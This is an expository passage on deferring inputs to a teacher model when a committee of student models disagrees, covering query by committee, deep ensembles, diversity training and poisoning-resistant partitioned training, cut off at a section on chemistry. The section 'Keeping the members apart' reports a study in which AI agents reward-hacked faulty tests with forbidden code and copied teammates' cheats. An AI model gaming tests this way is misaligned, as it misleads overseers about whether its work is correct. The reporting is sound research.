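# Using disagreement among models to decide when to defer an input

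## Deferring an input when models disagree

Many machine-learning systems use a small model, called the student, for most inputs and a more accurate model that needs more compute, called the teacher, for the rest. Engineers make the student by distillation, which means they collect the teacher's outputs on many inputs and train the student to reproduce them. A good student matches its teacher on most inputs while using much less compute. It fails on the others, and the failure may not be visible in its output because wrong answers have the same form as right ones.

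Running the teacher on every input would expose the student's failures, but it would also cancel the saving from using the student. The operator therefore needs a rule for deciding which inputs to defer to the teacher and which to leave to the student. The simplest rule, as described in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), defers an input when the probability the student assigns to its best answer falls below a fixed threshold. But that probability comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt, and neural networks are "notoriously overconfident", as Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a survey of open problems in AI safety.

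A committee gives a different signal. The operator trains several students separately, gives each the same input and compares their answers. When the committee defers to a larger language model, as in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), engineers call the arrangement a cascade. If the input has one right answer and two members differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the operator learns this without knowing the right answer. Agreement doesn't show that the members are right, because they may all have made the same mistake. Running the extra students also takes compute. If one student uses a hundredth of the teacher's compute, a committee of five that defers one input in ten uses 5 percent for the students and 10 percent for the teacher, or 15 percent of what the teacher alone would use.

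Distillation is also the core of iterated amplification, a training scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model and assembles an answer from the replies. Together, the person and the copies are slower but more capable than one copy alone. The model then trains on their answers, and copies of the improved model serve as helpers in the next round. The experiments used a hand-written procedure in place of the person, and the model learned five toy algorithmic tasks almost as quickly as it did from the true answers. Because the trained model helps produce the next round's answers, a mistake that nobody notices in one round can enter the training data of the next.

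### Query by committee

Watching for disagreement among models predates distillation and began as a way to reduce the number of labels needed for training. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained a committee of students on the same labelled data, then asked a teacher to label an input that half the committee classed as positive and half as negative. They added the newly labelled input to the training data, retrained the students and repeated the process.

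Their simplest example is the high-low game. A teacher labels numbers "high" if they are above a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1, and "low" if they are below it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.62 and the teacher has labelled 0.20 and 0.50 low and 0.90 high. Any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.90 fits these labels, and the set of all cut-offs that fit is called the version space. A student is a cut-off picked at random from this set. Two students at 0.58 and 0.75 both label 0.30 low and 0.95 high. The teacher's labels for those numbers would add nothing, because every cut-off in the version space gives the same labels. The students disagree on 0.70. The teacher labels it high, which rules out every cut-off above 0.70 and reduces the width of the version space from 0.40 to 0.20.

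The question also reduces the students' expected error. A student is wrong on exactly the numbers between its own cut-off and the true one, and two points picked at random from an interval are on average a third of its length apart. The expected error was therefore 0.40/3, or 13.3 percent, before the question and 6.7 percent after it.

The gain is large over a longer run. A learner that always asks about the midpoint halves the version space each time, so ten questions starting from the full interval reduce the expected error to 1/3,072, about 0.03 percent. With labels for numbers picked at random, the expected error after *P* labels is 2/(3(*P* + 2)), which is still 5.6 percent after ten. Matching the ten midpoint questions would take 2,046 random labels. A committee of two does not find the exact midpoint, but Freund, Seung and colleagues calculated in *Information, prediction, and query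 by committee* that each of its questions yields about 0.84 of a bit of information on average, against one bit for perfect halving. If a fraction χ of the version space labels an input high, two random students disagree on it with probability 2χ(1 − χ), which is largest when χ is one half, so choosing inputs by disagreement favors those that divide the candidates most evenly.

The 1992 paper worked out two toy problems. A general theorem came in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), by Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby. Suppose that each question yields at least *g* bits on average, whatever came before, and that the set of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension *d* (a measure of how many different labellings the set can produce). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the students reach any chosen error ε after the committee has examined at most *m* inputs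 and asked for fewer than

(10(*d* + 1)/*g*) · ln(4*m*/δ)

labels. Here *m* grows roughly as 1/ε. Since it enters the formula only through a logarithm, an error a hundred times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of questions instead of multiplying them by a hundred. Put the other way round, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions.

The proof uses the fact that the rate of disagreement between two students equals a student's error rate. This is important for deferral because we can measure disagreement on unlabeled inputs, whereas measuring error directly requires labels. The two rates are equal because the learner knows nothing about the true rule beyond the labels seen so far. In the theorem's probability model, the teacher is therefore one more random draw from the version space, just as each student is, so two students disagree with each other exactly as often as one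 student disagrees with the teacher.

This is strong support for the method, but it depends on the true rule being among the candidates and on the labels being free of noise. Freund and colleagues called this their "main unrealistic assumption" in the earlier paper, and in 1997 they still listed noisy labels, and rules that no candidate matches, as open problems. The assumption is doubtful for a distilled student, which is smaller than its teacher by design and may well be unable to represent the teacher's exact behaviour.

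Even where the assumption holds, equal rates do not mean that errors and disagreements fall on the same inputs. If the two students' cut-offs are 0.70 and 0.75 and the teacher's is still 0.62, both students wrongly label 0.66 low, so they agree. This happens whenever the teacher's cut-off lies to one side of both students' and the input falls between it and the nearer one. If the three cut-offs are random points on an interval, the teacher's is outermost two times in three, and the gap next to it averages a quarter of the interval. The two students are therefore wrong together on an average share of inputs equal to a sixth of the interval's width. With a version space 0.40 wide, that is 6.7 percent of inputs, half of the 13.3 percent on which a single student errs. Ten students drawn the same way would be unanimously wrong on only 0.6 percent. A bigger committee helps this much because its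 members are independent draws from a set that contains the truth, and a set of trained networks need not satisfy either condition.

### From choosing a label to choosing who answers

The same test can decide whether a system should answer at all. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) points out that a classifier that can decline to answer can also be used directly to choose which inputs a learner asks about, with the learner requesting a label wherever the classifier declines.

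El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the strictest strategy, which answers only when every candidate that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the true rule is one of the candidates, any unanimous answer matches it, so the strategy never errs. They also proved that no other error-free strategy answers more often. With a finite set of candidates, the share of inputs it refuses shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. But with an infinite set, such as all the straight-line boundaries between two classes, it must refuse every input under some input distributions.

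Refusing to answer can still be worthwhile. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is a better reply than a wrong number. Their system translated questions into database queries and answered only when all the translation rules consistent with its training data agreed. On GeoQuery, a standard test set for this task, it made no errors on the questions it answered, even though the data broke some of the method's assumptions, and it recovered 59 percent of the full queries. It needed to compare only two rules per input because the consistent rules formed a convex set, and two suitably random members of that set agree, with probability one, only where all of them do. Neural networks that fit the same data do not form such a set,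 so agreement between two of them, or among ten, carries no comparable guarantee.

Taylor and colleagues applied this line of work to AI safety, where the system defers to a human overseer. They retell a parable about a network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, every Soviet tank appeared on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, and the network learned to sort by brightness. If a system kept two candidate rules, one based on the tank and one on brightness, the rules would disagree about a sunny picture of an American tank, and the system would ask a person. If all the candidates relied on brightness, they would agree that the tank was Soviet, and the system would not ask. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor and colleagues worked, lists as one of the main problems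 with this approach the assumption that the true model is among the candidates, since the real world is too large for any hypothesis a system can hold to capture fully.

A missed error also does more harm when disagreement is used to decide whether to answer an input rather than whether to request its label. In query by committee, if both students are wrong about an input and agree, the learner skips one useful question. It draws two fresh students for the next input and will probably come across the same gap again before training ends. In a deferral scheme, the members are usually fixed, and the wrong answer may lead a patient to take the wrong dose or a payment to leave an account, with no later question to correct it. Taylor and colleagues had such settings in mind when they judged a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy insufficient, because a single error could be "highly undesirable".

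In the older method, the students disagree less often as they improve, so finding an input on which they disagree takes longer. Seung and colleagues considered this a practical drawback. For an operator who pays for every call to the teacher, it is an advantage, because fewer disagreements mean fewer calls, provided that the students also make fewer errors and have not merely become more alike.

### The four outcomes for one input

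For any one input, the members either agree or differ, and their most common answer is either right or wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports rates from which we can count all four combinations. Four language models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH-500 benchmark once. The counting method is the same as for students of a common teacher, although these models were not. The third column of the counts below assumes a scheme that defers every input without a unanimous answer.

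| Members | Most common answer | What the scheme does | Problems out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | Keeps the input and answers correctly | 423 |
| Disagree | Right | Calls the teacher, though the committee's answer would have served | 55 |
| Disagree | Wrong | Calls the teacher, which may correct the error | 20 |
| Agree | Wrong | Keeps the input and answers wrongly | 2 |

Such a scheme would call the teacher 75 times and catch 20 of the 22 wrong answers. The 20 would include any problem on which all four models were wrong but gave different answers, since any disagreement triggers a call. The scheme would miss the two errors on which the models agreed, though that count is uncertain because a case study in the same paper reports no unanimous errors on its pooled mathematics problems.

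An operator can choose a looser threshold and keep some split inputs, such as those on which three of four members agree. Some wrong answers will then get through, but the disagreement scores are still in the log, so a reviewer can find the split inputs and send them to the teacher. When an input is deferred even though the majority is right, the call to the teacher is unnecessary, and the operator can see this from the teacher's answer.

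Agreement on a wrong answer, or false agreement, is the only one of the four outcomes that goes unnoticed. Liu calls its frequency the "shared-error floor", and *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses "synchronized failure" for cases where all three members of a medical committee give the same wrong answer. The disagreement score is zero, as it is when every member is right, so no threshold on that score can separate the two cases. Counting false agreements requires the right answers for inputs that the committee did not defer.

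## Choosing and training the members of the committee

A committee exposes an error only if at least one member avoids it or makes a different one. Members tend to make the same errors when the cause is shared, such as a wrong label in the training data or a misleading feature that all of them learned. The operator therefore has to decide what to vary between members. The options range from asking one model the same question several times, which takes the fewest resources, to giving each member its own architecture, training data and teacher, which takes the most.

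### Repeated answers from one model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical scheme that collects five answers to each prompt and scores how much they differ in meaning. This needs no extra training, but the model must generate five answers instead of one.

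Five answers sampled from one model all come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Repeated sampling can therefore show that the model's probabilities are spread over several answers, but it does little to expose a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability. If that probability is 0.98, all five samples will return the wrong answer about nine times in ten.

### Separate random starts

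Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out what has become the standard recipe for a committee of neural networks, known as a deep ensemble. For distilled students, whose labels come from the teacher, it has four steps:

1. Choose one architecture and a training loss that is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The usual loss for classification, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, meets this condition.
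2. Give each network its own random starting weights. The recommended number of networks is five.
3. Train every network on the whole dataset, separately and with the examples in a different random order. (The original recipe also adds slightly altered inputs that are hard to classify, but this step is optional.)
4. Run all the networks on each new input and average their probabilities. The disagreement is how far the members' probabilities lie from that average.

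On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network had an error rate of 22.2 percent. Averaging the predictions of two networks reduced it to 20.5 percent, five to 19.1 percent and ten to 18.7 percent. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that five is still the common choice and calls deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty.

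Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, so every available answer was wrong. The averaged probabilities became less concentrated as the committee grew, which a deferral rule requires. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Members trained on the same data can still give different answers if they start from different random weights. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one direction for each weight. Training moves downhill from the starting point, and the landscape has many valleys of nearly equal depth, so different starts can lead to different valleys. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this picture by training image classifiers from several random starts. The finished networks had similar accuracy, but their weights bore almost no resemblance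 to one another. Networks with different weights can still give identical answers, because renumbering a network's internal units changes its weights without changing its output. So they also compared predictions, and found that networks from different starts disagreed much more often than versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

Methods that use less computation build a committee from a single training run, either by saving several versions along the way or by making random changes to the finished network. Dropout makes such changes by switching off a random part of the network each time it runs. Fort and colleagues found that the resulting networks made predictions close to the original's. On photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data, the average divergence between members was 0.384 for networks trained from separate random starts and 0.153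 for saved versions of one run. It was between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of sampling around a finished network. Randomly ordering the training examples also added some variety, but less than randomizing the starting weights did.

Even separate starts leave some errors in common. If two classifiers choose among *C* classes, each with accuracy *a*, and their errors are independent, they differ on a share of inputs equal to

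2*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² · (*C* − 2)/(*C* − 1).

If two classifiers are each 90 percent accurate on ten classes, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they disagree on 18.9 percent of inputs and give the same wrong answer on about 0.1 percent. The networks in the experiments disagreed less often than this calculation predicts.

### Disagreement away from the training data

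Training pushes every member towards the same answers on the training inputs. Members' predictions on other inputs are generally unconstrained, as Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* points out. Suppose two members separate two classes with the straight lines *y* = 0.1*x* and *y* = −0.1*x*. Both fit the training data, which all lie between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, with no points between the lines. The lines are 0.2 apart at *x* = 1 but 10 apart at *x* = 50, and the members disagree about every input between them. Members are therefore more likely to disagree about inputs unlike the training data.

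Models trained from different random starts don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then showed them artificial images made by blending the two digits or extrapolating beyond them. Pairs trained in the ordinary way were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes. Further out, they were confident even though the images no longer resembled either digit. Different random starts allow members to differ, but if one simple rule fits the training data, most members may still learn it.

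### A committee or one larger model

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement gives any information that a single network could not. They measured uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class. With this measure, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement (the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes). For example, suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class, with an uncertainty of 0.50. Each member's own uncertainty is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.32.

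Researchers trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, with five random starts for each. They then compared ordinary test images with images that others had collected separately or deliberately corrupted. The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as expected. But among images about which the individual members were equally unsure, they disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, and the differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on unfamiliar images thus came with extra doubt within each member, which an operator could have measured using one network.

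Another of their experiments compared four copies of a network called ResNet-18 with one larger network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had nearly the same average squared error in their probabilities on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newer test set collected in the same way (0.210). They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. Committees were not unusually robust either. Their accuracy on shifted data could be predicted from their accuracy on ordinary data, as it could for single networks, and mixing architectures did not change this. Abe and colleagues still recommend committees as a convenient way to improve accuracy, but they warn against treating disagreement as a reliable measure of uncertainty when the right answers are unavailable.

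The variance among the members equals the amount by which averaging reduces their squared error, and a larger network tends to reduce the error on the same images. The teacher is usually a larger network, so disagreement should mark many of the inputs on which calling the teacher will help. The result about individual doubt is a concern, so an operator should check whether the committee finds more errors than one student's own confidence would, at the same number of calls to the teacher. The experiments don't settle this, because they compared familiar with unfamiliar images rather than right with wrong answers.

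Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) partly answer this challenge in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They found that disagreement within a committee of language models shrinks as the models grow, but more slowly than the error caused by the models' limited capacity. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the total uncertainty, and a committee becomes more competitive with a single larger model. Their analysis also supports part of the challenge, because disagreement doesn't detect error due to limited capacity. No model of that size can represent the right rule, so all the members miss it, which is a serious limitation for distilled students.

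### Committees of fine-tuned language models

Training five full copies of a language model can be too expensive, so recent work often uses adapters instead. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 consists of two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The operator stores one large model and five small adapters for the committee.

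In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, the committee consists of five rank-8 adapters, each trained with a different random seed for one pass through the data. Each member answers once and always picks the most likely next word, so differences between the answers come from the adapters, not random sampling. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies similar methods to reward models, which score the answers of other models. The members of each committee share one language model but differ in their adapters, in a small output network added on top, or in which units dropout switches off before the final layer.

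*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that adapters retain much of the benefit of deep ensembles for accuracy and calibration with a fraction of the computation. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. But a committee can be accurate and well calibrated on average while its members still make their remaining errors on the same inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members are less diverse when they share a larger fraction of their training before separating, and named this as a limitation of LoRA committees. Adapter members share all of the pretraining, which is where the model learned most of what it knows.

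Gillis and Trappenberg report a more extreme case with BatchEnsemble, in which the members share one set of weights and each rescales it with a few numbers. Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that such members made nearly identical predictions and behaved more like a single model than a committee. An operator considering adapters can test for this in advance by fully training two students from separate random starts and measuring how often they disagree on a sample of inputs. If the adapter members disagree far less often at similar accuracy, the adapters have saved resources but weakened the disagreement signal.

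### Different training data

A classic way to make members differ is bagging, which trains each member on *N* random draws, with replacement, from the *N* training examples. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37 percent when *N* is large, so each member sees only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, because random initialization already makes networks differ and the missing data reduces accuracy. Distillation can avoid this problem because the teacher can label new inputs, which lets an operator give each student different examples without giving it fewer. This requires more calls to the teacher during training.

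Training members on disjoint data goes further, because no two members share an example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this to protect a classifier from an attacker who plants corrupted examples in the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes how the method uses a hash, a fixed function of each example and its label, to assign the example to one of *k* partitions. One member trains on each partition, and the committee answers by majority vote. A planted example lands in one partition, so it can change only one member. Altering an existing example can affect two, since the altered version may land in a different partition.

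This makes it possible to prove how much corruption an answer can withstand. Suppose that 50 members vote 40 to 10 for an answer. Each planted example can corrupt at most one member, which switches one vote and narrows the lead by two. After 14 planted examples the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the answer stands. With 15 the attacker may be able to force a tie. Levine and Feizi could prove that, for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, more than 500 planted examples would not change the answer. The equivalent figure was nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method works only if members can learn well from a small share of the data, which is harder with photographs than with digits.

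A committee that defers whenever its members disagree is harder to push into a wrong answer than one that votes. If all five members would normally answer an input correctly, an attacker who corrupts one partition can cause a disagreement, and so an unnecessary call to the teacher, but would have to corrupt all five to make the members agree on a wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to accidental faults, such as a single wrong answer from the teacher that enters one student's data. It doesn't apply to a mistake that the teacher makes consistently, because examples of it will appear in every partition, or to a fault in a pretrained model from which all the students start.

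### Training students to disagree

None of these methods deals directly with a misleading feature that runs through all the data, like the brightness of the tank photographs. Every student may learn such a feature, even if the students have different random starts and train on different shares of the data. Two methods published in 2022 address this by training students to give the same answers on labelled inputs and different answers on unlabelled ones.

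In the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, called D-BAT, the first student trains as usual. The second then trains to minimise

Σ −ln *p*₂(*y*) + α · Σ −ln[*p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0)].

The first sum is over the labelled inputs, and *p*₂(*y*) is the probability that the second student gives to the right label. The other sum is over the unlabelled inputs. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two students would give different labels if each sampled a label from its own probabilities, so the penalty is large when they agree. The number α is the weight of this penalty.

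For example, suppose the labelled data contains red circles with label 1 and blue squares with label 0. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, and the first student has learned to use colour. The unlabelled data contains red squares and blue circles.

| Input | Label in the training data | First student (colour) | Second student (shape) | What the scheme does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keeps the input |
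| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps the input |
| Red square | None | 1 | 0 | Defers |
| Blue circle | None | 0 | 1 | Defers |

Suppose each student gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95, there is one input of each kind, and α is 1. The second student's loss on each labelled input is 0.05 under either rule. If it also uses colour, the penalty on each unlabelled input is −ln(0.095), or 2.35, and the total loss is 4.81. If it uses shape, the penalty is −ln(0.905), or 0.10, and the total loss is 0.30. Training therefore favours shape, and the committee disagrees on exactly the inputs for which the labelled data do not show which feature determines the label.

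The result depends on the choice of unlabelled data. If it contained only more red circles and blue squares, the penalty would push the second student away from correct answers without pointing it to a new feature. If every unlabelled image had a black border and no labelled image did, the second student could avoid the penalty by keeping the colour rule and reversing its answer whenever it detected a border. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

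In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) noted that two members can disagree on every unlabelled input and still use the same feature, if one reverses the other's answers. Their method, DivDis, minimises the mutual information between the members' answers, which measures how much one answer helps to predict the other. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common in the unlabelled data, a colour rule and a shape rule have zero mutual information. The colour rule has one bit of mutual information with either a copy of itself or its reverse, so the loss penalises both pairs. DivDis also takes less compute than training separate networks, because its members are separate output layers on one shared network. However, if the shared network discards a feature, none of the members can use it.

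Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every training image of a waterbird had water in the background and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary committee of two scored 34.8 percent, while DivDis scored 82.4 percent after using 16 extra labels to choose the better of its two members. The study did not test deferral, which would keep both members and send their disagreements to the teacher, but it shows that one member had learned a rule that the ordinary committee missed. D-BAT also improved accuracy on slides of possible tumours from several hospitals. The better of two ordinary members was right on 80.3 percent of slides from a new hospital. D-BAT raised this to 93.1 percent when the unlabelled slides came from that hospital and to 88.8 percent when they came from another.

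Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted D-BAT to ImageNet, where no separate set of unfamiliar images was readily available. Their method encourages members to disagree on the training images where the committee currently performs worst. To save compute, they compared one random pair of members at a time and trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

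Five members of an ordinary committee gave an average of 1.05 distinct answers per image on standard test images and 1.31 on photographs from iNaturalist, whose categories do not appear in ImageNet. One version of the paper's committee separated the two sets much more clearly, with averages of 1.36 and 4.68. But the version that was best at detecting corrupted images gave 5.00 distinct answers even on standard images. If a scheme deferred every input on which the members disagreed, that committee would send every input to the teacher, so it would be useful only with a finer measure of disagreement.

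### When forced disagreement lowers accuracy

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 committees with an extra term in the loss that encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73 percent of 86 committees of small networks. However, it made 61 percent of 134 committees of large networks worse, and another 29 percent showed no significant change. On ImageNet, encouraging disagreement at the strongest setting lowered the accuracy of a committee of three from 71.5 to 70.2 percent.

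They attribute this to large networks already being confident and right on most inputs. If three members all give the right class a probability of 0.98, the only way to make them differ is to move at least one away from the right answer. The loss term also can't act on errors alone, and in their tests an ordinary committee correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement rose. In a deferral scheme, each of those images would cause an unnecessary call to the teacher.

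These experiments encouraged disagreement on the labelled training images, whereas D-BAT and DivDis encourage it only on unlabelled inputs. This reduces the loss of accuracy but does not always eliminate it. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Pagliardini and colleagues measured 92 percent accuracy for an ordinary committee and 91.2 percent with D-BAT. Larger committees can lose more. With 50 members, the method of Rubinstein and colleagues reduced accuracy on standard ImageNet images from 85.5 to 83.6 percent, but raised it from 45.8 to 53.8 percent on ImageNet-R, a test set of images in a different style. Forced disagreement is therefore easiest to justify when the operator expects the inputs to change and has unlabelled examples of the new ones.

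### Architectures, base models and teachers

Members with different architectures can make different predictions even when the training loss doesn't reward disagreement. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 committees of four from 31 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, and 427 from 92 architectures trained on ImageNet. When the members were equally accurate, mixed committees did slightly better than committees of one architecture. Choosing more accurate members helped much more, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions. This is a strong argument for training five members with the best architecture if the operator only wants a good averaged answer. The argument is weaker for deferral, because disagreement won't reveal an error that all five members share, however rare it is. Mixing architectures could expose errors caused by one network's design, such as a limit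 on how much text it can read at once, but not errors caused by a misleading feature that any network would learn from the same data.

A language-model student usually starts from a pretrained base model, and students with the same base may inherit the same faults. Starting from different base models removes that common origin, although models from different developers may still have been trained on much of the same text. The operator also has to run and maintain several models instead of one, and the weakest one will cause many of the disagreements.

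Disagreement can reveal a teacher's own mistakes only if some committee members learn from a different teacher. Five perfect students of one teacher would all repeat its errors, and deferring those inputs to the teacher would return the same wrong answers. A committee trained by two teachers will split on an error that only one of them makes, but the operator then needs another way to settle the question, such as asking both teachers or a person. The teachers may also differ in style or on questions with several acceptable answers, and their students would copy those differences too.

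### Keeping the members apart

Members trained separately can still end up with the same error if they see each other's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by cheating with code that the instructions forbade. They could instead report the fault or submit correct code anyway. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file that listed their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

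Marking the bad answers did not stop the spread. When an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no marks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

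The study looked at rule-breaking in code rather than honest mistakes, but copying a teammate's answer defeats the purpose of a committee in either case. Five matching answers are weak evidence if four members had read the fifth member's answer. Members should therefore share no files, messages or logs, and a separate program should compare their answers after all have finished. Starting each input in a new conversation is also safer. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent rate among agents that had seen no cheat.

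Keeping members separate does not protect against a flaw in the instructions they all receive. Vaid found that one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, though none could see a teammate's work. An operator can reduce this risk by wording the prompt differently for each member.

For small students, training five from separate random starts is a reasonable default, since this takes little compute compared with running the teacher. The other options are worth the extra effort when the operator is concerned about a particular fault that the students might share.

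| What differs between members | What stays shared | Cost compared with one student | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices in sampling | All weights, data and the teacher | No extra training; one run per answer | Those where the model's own probabilities are spread over several answers |
| Adapters on one frozen model | Most weights, all pretraining and the teacher | A little extra training and storage; one run per member | Those that arise during fine-tuning |
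| Random starting weights and data order | Architecture, data and the teacher | Full training and one run per member | Those that depend on which solution training happens to reach |
| Disjoint training data | Architecture and the teacher | Less data per member, or more labels from the teacher | Those caused by a few bad examples |
| Answers on unlabelled inputs, through the loss | Labelled data and the teacher | Extra training, suitable unlabelled data and possibly more deferrals | Those caused by a misleading feature |
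| Architecture | Data and the teacher | Extra engineering | Those caused by one network design |
| Pretrained base model | The teacher, and probably much of the pretraining text | Several models to run and maintain | Those inherited from one base model |
| Teacher | Possibly data and architecture | Labels from a second teacher, and a way to settle splits | Those that only one teacher makes |

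## Scoring disagreement and setting the threshold

After training the members, the operator needs a score for how much their outputs differ on an input, and a threshold above which the scheme calls the teacher. The choice of score depends on whether the members produce labels, numbers or text. The operator has to set the threshold using inputs with known answers, because the same score can correspond to very different error rates in different committees.

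### Labels and probabilities

The simplest disagreement score is one minus the vote share, which is the fraction of members that give the most common answer. It needs only the members' labels, so it works even for models whose interface returns no probabilities. But the score is coarse. With five members it can take only five values, so a threshold that keeps any input with a four-to-one split must keep all of them.

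When members report probabilities, entropy gives a finer disagreement score. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero bits when one answer has all the probability and one bit when two answers have half each. The disagreement score is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Abe and colleagues' measure follows the same logic but uses squared probabilities instead of entropy.

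| Member A | Member B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

Two members that both predict 0.5/0.5 get a disagreement score of zero because their predictions are identical. Whether to defer such an input depends on the cause of the uncertainty. The teacher will do no better if the input is ambiguous, but it may well answer correctly if the students are just too small to learn the distinction. The score can't separate these cases, so an operator who wants to defer both should use the entropy of the average prediction, which is one bit in the top two rows. An input will still look safe by either measure if both members put 0.9 on the same wrong answer.

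### Numerical predictions in chemistry

For numerical outputs, the usual score is the variance of the members' predictions, or its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same units as the output. Four members that predict 10.0, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 have a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. Neither score depends on the true value, so both would be the same whether it was 10.3 or 15.

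Chemists have used this score for more than a decade. To simulate moving atoms, they need the forces on each atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), give accurate forces but are too slow to repeat that often. Chemists therefore train neural networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, on a limited number of DFT results, with the quantum calculation as the teacher and the networks as the students.

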